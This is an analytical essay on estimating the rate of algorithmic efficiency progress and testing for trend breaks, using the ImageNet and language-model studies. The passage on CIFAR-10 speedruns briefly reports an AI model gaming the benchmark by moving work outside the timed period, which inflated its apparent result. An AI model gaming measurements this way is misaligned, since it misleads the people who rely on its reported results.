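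The choice of date can also produce false breaks. Correia recounts that the economist Lawrence Christiano objected to treating break dates as known, because researchers may have picked them with the data in mind. Doornik's formula implies that an analyst who searches every date in a long series, but keeps the threshold of 3.84 meant for a known date, will find a false change in slope about 15% of the time. Doing this for five unrelated series raises the chance of at least one false break to more than half. Trying several lags, performance targets or shapes of break raises the risk further.

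The sup-F threshold accounts for searching over dates within one series, but not for searching over several series. A common remedy is to divide the 5% level by the number of tests, which limits false positives but reduces power. Testing 14 release dates this way would require an estimate of 2.9 standard errors, and a test at the true date would detect a doubled rate of progress only about 21% of the time. For a single series, the scan's threshold of 2.44 standard errors is a better choice because tests at nearby dates largely repeat each other.

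### Reading a null result

If the 24-model series gives an estimated slope change of zero, the 95% confidence interval is ±0.70 doublings a year. That range includes changes that would nearly halt progress, slowing it to 0.05 doublings a year, and changes that would nearly double the rate, to 1.45. This is evidence against very large and lasting changes, but a 50% acceleration fits the data almost as well as no change.

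Someone who starts with even odds between no change and a sharp 50% acceleration should still give the acceleration a probability of about 46% after a null result. If the alternative to no change were a doubled rate, its probability would fall to about 32%. Ho and colleagues also describe their comparison of language-model progress before and after several cut-off years as under-powered.

Even a precise null result would not show that a tool was useless, because the tool could have saved training time or kept progress from slowing. Readers need the confidence interval as well as the test result to see how large an effect the data can exclude.

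Low power also distorts positive results. In the 24-model series, an estimated acceleration must reach about 0.70 doublings a year to pass the known-date test. If the true change is 0.375, every estimate that passes overstates it by at least 85%.

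## Image recognition, 2012 to 2022

The best-known measurement of algorithmic efficiency uses only six models, a quarter as many as the 24-model example. It comes from image classification, in which a network names what a photograph shows. Researchers usually test this on ImageNet, whose standard version has about 1.28 million labelled training images. AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, was more accurate on ImageNet than any earlier system, and it set off the modern wave of interest in neural networks. Two studies have measured progress since then, both starting from AlexNet.

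### Retraining old networks

Hernandez and Brown took most of their networks from the example models that come with PyTorch and retrained them from scratch. They counted the operations each network needed to match AlexNet's top-5 accuracy of 79.1%, the share of test images for which the correct label is among a network's five best guesses. Six of the 16 networks in their results set a record for the lowest compute when they came out.

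| Network | Date | Passes through the data | Billion operations per image | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet | April 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet | July 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | July 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | May 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 44 |

The dates are those of the preprints, except AlexNet's, which comes from OpenAI's summary of the results. Every network processes the same number of images in a pass, so the gain depends only on the two middle columns. Their product is 90 × 0.77 = 69.3 for AlexNet and 4 × 0.39 = 1.56 for EfficientNet, which is 44 times less. A straight line fitted to the six gains on a log scale rises by 0.76 doublings a year, or one doubling every 16 months, which is the figure Hernandez and Brown published.

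Hernandez and Brown's count excludes lower precision, higher utilisation and better kernels, so cuDNN and tensor-core GPUs should affect the series only indirectly, through the designs they help researchers find. Hernandez and Brown credit the 44-fold gain to sparser connections, batch normalisation, residual connections, automated architecture search and better-sized networks. These ideas did not come from frameworks, but a convenient framework makes all of them easier to try.

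### An acceleration that rests on one model

PyTorch came out in January 2017. From GoogLeNet to MobileNet, efficiency doubled about every 23 months, and from MobileNet to EfficientNet it doubled about every 13 months. On these figures, the pace nearly doubled, and the change came within three months of PyTorch's release.

The pattern reverses if the later period starts with ShuffleNet, which appeared only 11 weeks after MobileNet.

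| Model where the two periods meet | Doubling time from GoogLeNet | Doubling time to EfficientNet |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNet (April 2017) | 23 months | 13 months |
| ShuffleNet (July 2017) | 15 months | 21 months |

ShuffleNet was almost twice as efficient as MobileNet. Progress seems to speed up after PyTorch if that jump is counted in the later period, and to slow down if it is counted in the earlier one.

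The broken-line regression avoids this choice because it uses all six points. With the bend at PyTorch's release, the slope before it is 0.77 doublings a year and the estimated change is −0.05. The 95% interval for the change runs from −0.92 to 0.83, so the data are consistent with anything from a complete halt in progress to a doubled rate. The interval is also too narrow if the errors are correlated, which may well be the case in a frontier series. Moving the bend to TensorFlow's release in November 2015 gives a change of −0.14 and a slightly wider interval.

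The series also can't separate the effects of the two frameworks, because TensorFlow and PyTorch both came out between September 2014 and April 2017, when it has no new record. PyTorch is an unlikely cause of the apparent acceleration, since MobileNet's preprint appeared only three months after PyTorch's release, and both MobileNet and EfficientNet came from Google, which developed TensorFlow.

### The flat years

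Researchers published many new networks between GoogLeNet and MobileNet. The most influential was ResNet, whose preprint appeared in December 2015. Its 50-layer version, ResNet-50, needed 1.9 times as much compute as GoogLeNet to match AlexNet, so it doesn't count as progress in this series. Two other well-known networks, VGG-11 and Wide ResNet-50, needed more compute than AlexNet.

These networks were designed for much higher accuracy. ResNet-50 eventually reached a top-5 accuracy of 92.8% in the retraining runs, compared with 88.0% for GoogLeNet, and was larger than it needed to be to match AlexNet's accuracy. When Hernandez and Brown shrank a ResNet-50 to a more suitable size, its efficiency at AlexNet's accuracy rose by a factor of 2.1. The smaller version would have needed about 8% less compute than GoogLeNet and set a new record, with an efficiency gain of about 4.7 times.

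Adding this point at December 2015 changes the trend again, so that efficiency barely moves for the 15 months after GoogLeNet and then doubles every 13 months until EfficientNet. However, nobody published such a network in 2015, and Hernandez and Brown shrank theirs with a method from the 2019 EfficientNet paper. The apparent speedup is therefore weak evidence for an effect of TensorFlow, which was released a month before ResNet.

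### Sensitivity to training details

Several of the gains depend on how the researchers trained the networks. At first, many networks matched AlexNet after exactly 31 passes, because the training recipe cut the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the network) by a factor of ten at that point. Hernandez and Brown replaced the sudden cuts with a smooth decline for every network except AlexNet. This often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four, or one to two doublings, which is comparable to the entire improvement from GoogLeNet to MobileNet (1.4 doublings).

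The starting point is also uncertain. AlexNet reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and the other 28 added 0.3 percentage points. If its creators had stopped at 62, the overall gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold, and the doubling time about 17 months.

EfficientNet, the last point in the series, needed only four passes. A fifth would have cut its gain to about 35 and lengthened the doubling time since MobileNet from 13 months to 15. The four-pass figure also came from EfficientNet's own developers, who shortened the usual warm-up at the start of training from five passes to one, so the training recipe differed from the one used for the other points.

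### Estimating the rate from published results

Erdil and Besiroglu retrained nothing. They collected the published accuracy, training compute and amount of data for 124 ImageNet models and fitted one equation to all of them:

logit(P) = logit(σ(C) × σ(D)) + error

C = α₁ + α_year × (year − 2012) + α_compute × ln(compute)

D = β₁ + β_year × (year − 2012) + β_data × ln(data)

P is top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the network's single best guess is correct. C and D are the logarithms of effective compute and effective data, with physical compute and data measured as multiples of AlexNet's. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1, and logit does the reverse. Since the equation multiplies two fractions, a shortage of either compute or data can limit accuracy.

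For AlexNet, the year term and both logarithms are zero, so only the fitted constants remain, α₁ = 0.889 and β₁ = 1.783. These give fractions of 0.71 and 0.86, which multiply to a predicted accuracy of 61%, close to AlexNet's actual 63%. With the same compute and data but 2022 methods, the predicted accuracy is 81%.

The rate of progress comes from comparing two of the coefficients. Each year adds α_year = 0.159 to C, and multiplying compute by some factor adds α_compute = 0.154 times the logarithm of that factor. A year of better algorithms therefore raises C as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.159/0.154), or 2.8, which is equivalent to doubling compute every eight months. Erdil and Besiroglu report nine months, the average over many resampled versions of their data, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months.

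That interval corresponds to about 0.5 to 3.4 doublings a year, a sevenfold range. It includes Hernandez and Brown's estimate of one doubling every 16 months, so the two studies are consistent. But the uncertainty about the average rate is much larger than any acceleration a tool is likely to have caused.

The equation also can't show an acceleration, because α_year is the same in every year. Erdil and Besiroglu would have preferred to estimate a separate efficiency level for each year, but they had too few models, mostly from the later years, and the results would have been too noisy. They warn against concluding that progress was constant, because their data can't reliably answer that question. The nine-month figure is therefore not evidence for or against a trend break.

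### Shares of progress

Erdil and Besiroglu also asked how much of the improvement in accuracy came from algorithms, compute and data. The difficulty is that the answer depends on which change comes first. Suppose a 2022 model uses 1,000 times AlexNet's compute and the same amount of data. According to their fitted equation, the combined changes raise accuracy from 61% to 85%:

| Order of the changes | Credit to algorithms | Credit to compute |
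|---|---|---|
| Algorithms first, then compute | 20 points | 4 points |
| Compute first, then algorithms | 10 points | 14 points |
| Average | 15 points | 9 points |

The Shapley value is the average over all possible orders. In this example it gives algorithms about 62% of the credit and compute 38%. When data changes too, the average covers six orders.

Algorithms account for 65% of the progress from AlexNet to ResNet-50, but only 42% of the progress from AlexNet to ViT-e, a much larger and more recent network. From ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L, the share is 25%. Overall, Epoch AI attributes roughly 45% of progress to compute, 45% to algorithms and 10% to data.

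The falling share doesn't show that algorithmic progress slowed. In the example above, raising the model's compute from 1,000 to a million times AlexNet's lowers the algorithmic share from 62% to 49%, although algorithms improve at the same rate. Shapley shares describe how much each input contributed over a period, so they can't be used to date when the pace of algorithmic progress changed.

### The choice of target

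Erdil and Besiroglu criticise the method of Hernandez and Brown because its result can depend heavily on the target accuracy. To illustrate this, they estimated how quickly the required compute halves at different targets.

| Top-1 accuracy | Halving time |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 months |
| 70% | 7.5 months |
| 80% | 6.7 months |
| 84% | 5.4 months |
| 88% | 0.7 months |

The estimates differ by a factor of more than ten, but nearly all the difference comes from the highest target. In the fitted equation, 2012 methods trained on the standard ImageNet data can't exceed 86% accuracy with any amount of compute. A target close to that ceiling requires enormous compute, so raising the ceiling slightly cuts the requirement drastically.

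A change in the accuracy target can look like a trend break. If researchers measured progress at 60% accuracy in the early years and at 84% later, the halving time would fall from 7.7 to 5.4 months, an apparent acceleration of 44%, even though every coefficient in the equation stayed the same.

The accuracy target does not explain why the two studies differ, however. Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that Hernandez and Brown found slower progress partly because AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target, but the halving time in the table is only 7.7 months at 60%, just below AlexNet's level. The table is calculated from Erdil and Besiroglu's own fitted equation, so it is not an independent test of Hernandez and Brown's method.

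Hernandez and Brown had also tried a harder target, ResNet-50's accuracy. They found a tenfold gain and a doubling time of 17 months, and were surprised that it was so close to 16. This check is weak because it compares only two models and the published details don't agree. OpenAI's table dates ResNet-50 to January 2015, 11 months before its preprint. Using the preprint's date, a tenfold gain means a doubling every 12 to 13 months. The compute figures in the same table imply a gain of about 23-fold, not tenfold, which would make progress faster still.

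### Does the second study capture better libraries?

Erdil and Besiroglu argue that their rate is also faster because their method captures improvements in software such as cuDNN, DeepSpeed and Triton, which retraining every model in a modern framework would hide. They left out later re-implementations of old models for the same reason. If they are right, their estimate includes some of the direct effect of tooling releases.

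Whether the results capture the effect of faster software depends on how the paper estimates compute. It uses two methods. The first multiplies the operations per image by the number of images and the number of passes through the dataset. Faster software doesn't change any of these numbers, so this method can't capture its effect. This also seems to be the main method, because the paper describes its estimates as based on the network's design, the size of the dataset and the number of passes.

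The second method starts from the hardware:

compute = training time × number of chips × peak speed × utilisation

Papers rarely report utilisation, so Erdil and Besiroglu often assumed 30%. Suppose a training run needs 90 units of arithmetic on a chip with a peak speed of 10 units an hour. Better libraries raise the true utilisation from 15% to 45%, but the analyst assumes 30% both times.

| | Old library | New library |
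|---|---|---|
| True utilisation | 15% | 45% |
| Training time | 60 hours | 20 hours |
| Estimated compute | 60 × 10 × 0.3 = 180 | 20 × 10 × 0.3 = 60 |
| True compute | 90 | 90 |

The estimate falls by a factor of three although the number of operations is the same. In this sense the second method does capture better libraries, but it wrongly counts them as a saving in FLOP. If the new library spread through the field over two years, the error would add about 0.8 doublings in each of those years. With an underlying doubling time of nine months, that would look like a 60% acceleration.

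Actual utilisation has probably changed less than this. OpenAI's *AI and Compute* estimates the compute for AlexNet and for VGG, a 2014 network, with both methods, and the two estimates imply a true utilisation of about 30% for each network. Hobbhahn later measured 13 image networks on a single GPU for Epoch AI and found that most ran at 30% to 75% utilisation. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* cites figures as low as 10% for projects that make little effort to optimise.

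Even large changes in utilisation could not explain the gap between the two studies. Over ten years, doubling every nine months instead of every 16 produces about 5.9 more doublings, or a factor of about 60. A rise in utilisation from 10% to 75% would contribute a factor of only 7.5, and only for models whose compute was calculated from training time. The wide uncertainty in the nine-month estimate is a simpler explanation.

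Mistaking the number format of a training run could cause a larger error, because chips with tensor cores are much faster at low-precision arithmetic. According to Epoch AI, the GPUs used in papers from 2018 had an average peak of about 9 trillion operations a second in the standard 32-bit format and 110 trillion in the 16-bit format. An analyst who assumed 32-bit arithmetic for a 16-bit run could underestimate its compute by a factor of up to 12. Efficiency would then appear to jump as researchers adopted the new chips.

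Hobbhahn also measured a utilisation of only about 4% for MobileNet v2 and EfficientNet-b0, which raises a question about the first study. He suspects that his measuring software miscounted their operations, but the figures were also low when he used a separate count. If the low figures are right, these networks reduce training time much less than they reduce the number of operations, because a network that does a tenth of the operations at a tenth of the utilisation takes just as long to train.

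### Newer evidence

Neither ImageNet series seems to have a successor. OpenAI invited researchers to submit new efficiency records, but in mid-2025 the list in its *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions* still ended with EfficientNet, so the first series stops before DeepSpeed, Triton and torch.compile came out. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) quotes the 44-fold gain, and Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, still lists Erdil and Besiroglu among the sources for the rate of efficiency progress.

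More recent work on image networks mostly measures training time. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports on AlgoPerf, a contest in which entrants could change only the training algorithm and had to use the same networks and hardware. The winning entry was about 28% faster than the baseline on average across eight tasks. On one ImageNet task it needed less than half the baseline's time, but on the other, which used a ResNet, it didn't reach the target reliably. Only one entry did, and it took 97% of the allowed time. A single contest compares old and new methods only once, so it can't show whether progress sped up.

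A clearer example of a tool's effect comes from CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small images that researchers use for quick experiments. Jordan (2024), in *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU*, trained the same network with and without torch.compile. The compiler cut training time from 3.83 to 3.29 seconds, while the operation count stayed at 3.6 × 10¹⁴. The reduction in time equals 0.22 of a doubling, or three to four months of progress at the 16-month rate, but a measure based on FLOP would show no progress.

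Faster training can also speed up research. Jordan calculates that confirming an improvement of 0.02 percentage points takes about 133 training runs. Those runs take 11 hours on one GPU at a standard five minutes each, and about seven minutes in total with his method. He doesn't measure whether researchers find more improvements as a result.

The CIFAR-10 record has since fallen further, and the latest improvement came from an AI model. Fulcrum (2026), in *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, gave three AI models the existing record of 1.98 seconds and asked them to beat it. Only Claude Fable 5 succeeded. It started training on smaller versions of the images, a trick already common in fast ImageNet training. Its runs initially appeared about 22% faster than the old record, but part of that came from tactics such as moving work outside the timed period. After Fulcrum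 removed these, the best run took 1.83 seconds, 7.6% faster than the old record.

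## Language models, 2012 to 2023: rates before and after each cut-off year

Language modelling offers a much larger sample than ImageNet and the closest thing to a published test for a trend break. A language model reads text as a series of tokens, each a word or part of a word, and predicts the next one. Ho and colleagues gathered more than 400 such models from 2012 to 2023. The analysis needed each model's publication date, test score, training data size and number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and about 231 models had all four. Most scores came from published papers, and the researchers evaluated 25 models themselves.

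The score is perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 20 means the model does as well, on average, as if it were guessing among 20 equally likely tokens. The loss is the natural logarithm of perplexity, so a perplexity of 20 is a loss of about 3.0. The scores come from three standard collections of text. WikiText-103 and WikiText-2 consist of Wikipedia articles, and Penn Treebank, which is older, consists of newspaper text.

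### From loss to a doubling time

Ho and colleagues started from a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's loss from its size and its training data, and added terms for the passage of time:

L = exp[a − α_year·(Y − Y₀) − α_param·ln(N/N₀)] + exp[b − β_year·(Y − Y₀) − β_data·ln(D/D₀)]

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. N₀ and D₀ are low reference values taken from the dataset. Y is the publication date in years and Y₀ is a reference year. The constants a and b differ between the three text collections, because some texts are harder to predict. The other four coefficients are the same for every model.

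| Coefficient | What it measures | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| α_param | Benefit of more parameters | 0.068 | 0.045 to 0.127 |
| α_year | Yearly progress in using parameters | 0.004 | −0.058 to 0.032 |
| β_data | Benefit of more data | 0.040 | 0.023 to 0.062 |
| β_year | Yearly progress in using data | 0.036 | −0.002 to 0.080 |

One year of progress lowers the first exponent by α_year. Multiplying the parameters by a factor g lowers it by α_param·ln g. The two effects are equal when ln g = α_year/α_param, so the time in which progress is worth a doubling of the parameters is

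T_N = ln 2 × α_param/α_year = 0.693 × 0.068/0.004 = 11.8 years.

The same reasoning for data gives

T_D = ln 2 × β_data/β_year = 0.693 × 0.040/0.036 = 0.77 years.

Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D operations, so the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data add up to the growth rate of effective compute:

1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D, which gives T_C = 0.72 years, or 8.7 months.

These coefficients are rounded. The reported figure is 8.4 months, the median over 100 resampled versions of the data, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, the compute needed to reach a given loss falls by a factor of about 2.7 a year.

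The split between parameters and data is much less reliable than the total. Both yearly coefficients have intervals that include zero, but when one comes out high the other comes out low, so their errors partly cancel in the total. The equation also can't separate gains from algorithms that learn more from the same text and gains from better-chosen text, so the 8.4-month figure includes some progress in data quality.

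In the version published at the NeurIPS conference later in 2024, Ho and colleagues changed the March preprint's estimate for the same equation to 6.1 months, with a 90% interval of 3.3 to 11.3. Pooling the different equations they tried gives 7.5 months. The published abstract rounds this to about 8 months, with a 90% interval of around 2 to 22 months.

### The cut-off test

To allow the rate of progress to change, Ho and colleagues added a dummy variable, x, which is 0 for models from before a chosen cut-off year and 1 for models from that year onward. They describe this step only in words. One way to write it is to replace α_year with α_year + δ·x, and to do the same for β_year, so that each period has its own rate and doubling time. They did this for each cut-off year from 2016 to 2020.

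The paper shows the resulting doubling times in a chart but doesn't print the numbers. It describes the later rate as faster at all five cut-offs, with a difference that was "very pronounced" for 2017 and usually marginal for the others.

The table lists these results alongside the tools released in the preceding 12 months. Its last column shows the results the test should give if the pace had doubled at the start of 2017. That calculation assumes the models are spread evenly from 2012 to the end of 2023 and fits a separate line on each side of the cut-off.

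| Cut-off (start of year) | Tools released in the previous 12 months | Reported difference | Later rate ÷ earlier rate if the pace doubled in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | TensorFlow | Small | 1.96 |
| 2017 | None in the list of major releases | Very pronounced | 2.00 |
| 2018 | PyTorch, tensor-core GPUs | Small | 1.86 |
| 2019 | Hugging Face Transformers | Small | 1.67 |
| 2020 | Megatron-LM | Small | 1.52 |

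Ho and colleagues conclude that the test gives no strong evidence of a drastic speedup, but that it has too little statistical power to rule out weaker effects. The published version revises the estimates but keeps this conclusion.

The uncertainty in the overall rate indicates how low the statistical power is. The interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months corresponds to 0.84 to 2.67 doublings a year, or about 0.9 either side of the middle. Splitting an evenly spread series at its midpoint leaves each line with half the models and half the years, so the difference between the two slopes has four times the standard error of a single slope fitted to the whole series. By that rule, the two rates would have to differ by about 3.7 doublings a year for the difference to be detectable, while the average rate is only 1.4. The rule is rough because some of the uncertainty comes from the scaling coefficients,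 which both periods share, but even half that margin would exceed the average rate.

The rate was faster after the cut-off year in all five comparisons. However, the comparisons use the same models and differ only in the cut-off year, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to five.

### Why the neighbouring years matter

A lasting change at the start of 2017 should have been almost as visible at the 2016 and 2018 cut-offs, as the table's last column shows, but the reported differences for those years were small.

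Moving the cut-off from 2016 to 2017 shifts only the 2016 models from the later period to the earlier one, and moving it again to 2018 shifts only the 2017 models. The striking result therefore depends on which period includes the models from those two years, much as the apparent acceleration on ImageNet depended on which period included ShuffleNet.

Noise could hide a real change at one of these cut-offs. This is plausible for 2016, which leaves very few models in the earlier period, but less so for 2018, which leaves more data in that period than the 2017 cut-off does.

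### PyTorch, the Transformer and new GPUs

PyTorch was released in January 2017, almost exactly when the trend breaks. Its adoption fits the break less well, because TensorFlow was still more widely used at NLP conferences in 2018, and most models from early 2017 would have been built with older tools.

If PyTorch's spread had steadily raised the pace of progress, doubling it by the start of 2019, then with models spread evenly over time, the later rate would be 1.93 times the earlier one at the 2017 cut-off and 1.96 times at the 2018 cut-off. A PyTorch effect should therefore be at least as clear in 2018 as in 2017, but the observed change was less clear in 2018.

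The Transformer, also from 2017, is more likely to have had a large effect on efficiency. Ho and colleagues estimated its contribution by including in their equation a constant below one that multiplies the loss of every Transformer. Their data contained 103 Transformers and 127 other models, mostly recurrent networks such as the LSTM. The Transformer lowered the loss by 4.6%, with a 95% interval of 3.0% to 7.0%.

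An older design would need an estimated 7.2 times as much compute for the same reduction, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7. Such a small drop in loss takes so much compute because loss falls slowly with scale. Using 7.2 times the compute means multiplying both parameters and data by about 2.7, which cuts the two terms of the equation by only 6.5% and 3.9%.

The 7.2-fold gain is 2.85 doublings, or almost two years of progress at the average pace. The published version raises the estimate to 9.6-fold, with a 90% interval of 4.3 to 34.5. Gundlach and colleagues ran their own training experiments and attribute 72% of the efficiency gains they measured to the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer, on a log scale at 2023 levels of compute. By comparison, the 7.2-fold gain is only about 20% of the total in the 2024 study.

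A single large gain can make the slope after a cut-off steeper even if the underlying pace of progress has not changed. The earliest GPT-type Transformer in the dataset dates from 2018. If the whole field had switched to this architecture in the middle of that year, the one-time gain would have added about 0.41 doublings a year to the slope after the 2017 cut-off, an apparent acceleration of nearly 30%. It would have added slightly more, 0.46, after the 2016 cut-off. The Transformer could therefore explain why later rates tend to be faster, but not why 2017 stands out.

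New GPUs are a weaker explanation, because faster chips don't directly affect a measure based on parameters and data. They could matter indirectly by allowing larger models. Ho and colleagues see an acceleration in compute, but place it around 2018.

Older designs could help separate these causes. If LSTMs also improved faster after 2017, the Transformer could not be the reason, and a general tool such as PyTorch would look more likely. Ho and colleagues estimated the average pace without Transformers, which removed about half of the data. Their central estimate was a doubling in efficiency every 8.8 months, with a 95% interval of −30.6 to 34.8 months. A negative doubling time means that efficiency was falling, so these data can't establish that the older designs were improving at all, let alone whether they sped up. The 90% interval in the published version, −11.7 to 8.0 months, also includes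 negative values.

### Sparse data and changes in scoring

The early part of the series has few models, partly because, as Ho and colleagues note, papers didn't always report details such as parameter counts. The earliest model with known training compute dates from 2014. The earlier rate in the 2017 test is therefore estimated from a small number of models, and a few unusually good ones from the start of the period, or poor ones from 2016, could make it look slow.

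Changes in how models split text into tokens could also look like faster progress. Early language models usually used whole words, and later ones often used parts of words. In one LSTM, switching to parts of words cut perplexity by about 30% with no change to the design. Measured progress cuts perplexity by about 10% a year, so the switch matched more than three years of progress.

Ho and colleagues expect this change to appear once, around the time of the first GPT model in 2018, which is too late to explain the 2017 result well. When they added vocabulary size to the equation, the doubling time fell only from 8.4 to 8.0 months. This supports the average rate, but it doesn't test the difference between the two periods.

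Training data may have had the opposite effect. GPT-2, from 2019, learned from text that left out Wikipedia, which put it at a disadvantage on WikiText. In a later experiment with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text without changing the total amount of data cut WikiText perplexity from 8.27 to 5.59. Models like GPT-2 may therefore look less efficient than they were, which would hide some progress after 2017.

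Testing several cut-off years also raises the chance of a false positive. Five independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive 23% of the time, although the chance is lower here because the five cut-offs share most of their data. A lasting effect of PyTorch or the Transformer should have appeared at the neighbouring cut-offs too, so sparse early data and the choice among several dates together explain an isolated result in 2017 better than either of them does.

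The last cut-off is the start of 2020, so the test also can't isolate any effect of the later tools DeepSpeed, Triton, FlashAttention and torch.compile. FlashAttention could affect this series even though it doesn't reduce the number of operations. It lets models process long passages with less time and memory, and a model given more of the preceding text predicts the next token better. Ho and colleagues estimate that, each year, longer passages may have lowered the loss by 10% to 60% as much as algorithmic progress did.

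### Estimates of the rate in 2026

More recent work mostly points to a faster rate, with even wider uncertainty. In a February 2026 Epoch AI essay, Anson Ho, lead author of the 2024 study, collected the available estimates and gave his own. His list includes estimates by Scher (2025) and by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), as well as the main result of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many tests into one capability scale and tracks how much compute models need to reach a given point on it.

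| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Reported range | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 study | 3× | 1.5× to 64× | 7.6 months |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3× | 2× to 40× | 7.6 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× | 2× to 50× | 4.6 months |
| Scher, overall judgement | 20× | 2× to 200× | 2.8 months |
| Ho's best guess, 2026 | 10× | 2× to 50× | 3.6 months |

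The ranges are not strictly comparable, because Scher's and Ho's personal guesses are 80% intervals and the others are mostly 95% intervals. In 2025, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, guessed about 4× a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites his figure alongside the 2024 study.

The rise from 3× to 10× does not show that progress accelerated. The 2024 study covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Ho's newer figure also covers post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions or reason through problems, and it includes better data throughout. Ho thinks progress may have sped up with the recent growth of post-training, but he does not present this as a measurement.

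Ho also doubts that changes in design and training methods alone explain the fast rates. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, which at 10× a year implies a million-fold gain in efficiency. He suspects that much of the gain came from better data and from innovations that help more at larger scale. Whitfill (2025) argues in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that selection bias may also distort the 2024 estimate.

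*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) casts doubt on a single rate for the whole field. It finds that algorithmic advances shared by all developers raised efficiency 7.5-fold over its sample period, while compute at the frontier grew nearly 5,000-fold. Developers differed by a factor of up to 61 in the compute they needed to reach a given capability. The 2024 equation has no term for such differences, so a change in which laboratories publish their results could look like a change in the rate of progress.

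The remaining disagreement about the rate of efficiency progress is large enough to affect forecasts. Tadepalli models whether AI systems that do AI research could make progress accelerate without extra compute or researchers. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in his answer, more than all the other inputs combined, and he notes that existing estimates of it differ by a factor of about ten.

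Nobody appears to have repeated the cut-off test on newer data. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, which lists the organisation's work up to September 2026, includes no such study. Ho and colleagues released their code and data, so other researchers could rerun the original test and publish the missing numbers. Extending it past 2023 would be harder, because developers often don't disclose how much compute they used, and few benchmarks stay difficult long enough to compare old models with new ones.

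## Why compute and algorithms are hard to separate

Estimates of algorithmic progress differ widely partly because most don't measure algorithms directly. Analysts estimate how much of the improvement in performance came from extra compute and credit the rest, the residual, to algorithms. Economists measure productivity in the same way, by subtracting the contributions of labour and capital from the growth of output and calling what remains productivity. Any mistake about labour or capital therefore ends up in the productivity figure.

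For AI models, the simplest version is

P = a + β·log₂ C + γ·t + error

P is performance, C is training compute and t is time in years. β is the improvement from one doubling of compute, and γ is the yearly improvement at constant compute. Dividing γ by β converts it into doublings of compute per year. If performance rises by G a year while compute grows by g doublings a year, the result is

rate of algorithmic progress = G/β − g

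Suppose performance rises by 3 points a year while compute doubles twice. If each doubling of compute adds 1 point (β = 1), compute explains 2 of the 3 points, and algorithms contribute the equivalent of 1 doubling a year. If each doubling adds only 0.75 points, the same 3-point gain is equivalent to 4 doublings, of which compute supplies 2 and algorithms the other 2. Underestimating β by 25% would therefore double the estimate of algorithmic progress in this example.

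Published results can be just as sensitive. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* fits an equation of this kind to scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and repeats the fit for smaller groups of models. For each group, the table shows the effect of compute and the algorithmic gain shared by all developers between the first and last thirds of the period (late 2022 to early 2025). The last three gains are calculated from the published coefficients.

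| Models in the fit | Effect of 10 times the compute (log-odds of a correct answer) | Shared algorithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| All 809 | 0.79 | 7.5-fold |
| 122 from major developers | 0.89 | 2.2-fold |
| The 61 of these with less compute | 1.10 | 1.7-fold |
| The 61 of these with more compute | 0.47 | 51-fold |

The estimated algorithmic gain is largest where compute appears to matter least. Larger models may really have gained more from new methods, or the low value of β may have inflated the residual. The estimated gains of 1.7-fold and 2.2-fold are also uncertain enough to be consistent with no progress.

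Compute and algorithms are hard to separate partly because the same improvement can be counted as either. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes a hypothetical developer that buys more chips, sees utilisation fall from 60% to 40%, and restores it with better software. If the developer reports a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain and an outsider counts the same improvement as growth in compute, multiplying the two figures counts it twice.

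### When compute rises with time

Developers have used more compute almost every year, so a model's date is a good guide to its compute. This makes it hard to tell the effect of one from the effect of the other. If the correlation between log compute and time is ρ, the standard error of γ is larger than it would be without the correlation by a factor of

1/√(1 − ρ²)

At a correlation of 0.9, the factor is 1/√0.19, or about 2.3, and making up for it would take 5.3 times as many models. So 24 models with this correlation give about as much information on the time trend as five models whose compute is uncorrelated with their dates. At a correlation of 0.95, the factor is 3.2.

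The errors in β and γ also tend to go in opposite directions. When the estimate of β is too low, the estimate of γ is usually too high, and both errors raise the ratio γ/β.

A test for a trend break adds a third term, the change in slope after the release date. Steady growth in compute does little harm to the estimate of this change, because the straight time trend already absorbs it. Compute growth that speeds up near the release is harder to separate from the change in slope. If compute and the third term had a correlation of 0.9 after removing the steady trend, the standard error of the change in slope in the 24-model example would rise from 0.355 to about 0.81 doublings a year. The acceleration would then have to be about 2.3 extra doublings a year, instead of one, for the test to have 80% power.

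Tensor-core GPUs, Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed could all have sped up compute growth around the time an analyst would look for faster algorithmic progress.

### Selection within a year

More data would reduce these errors but would not remove the bias that Whitfill describes. Ho and colleagues' equation has no term for differences between laboratories. Laboratories often choose how much compute and training data to use after seeing how well their methods work in small experiments, and the analyst can see those amounts but not the quality of the methods.

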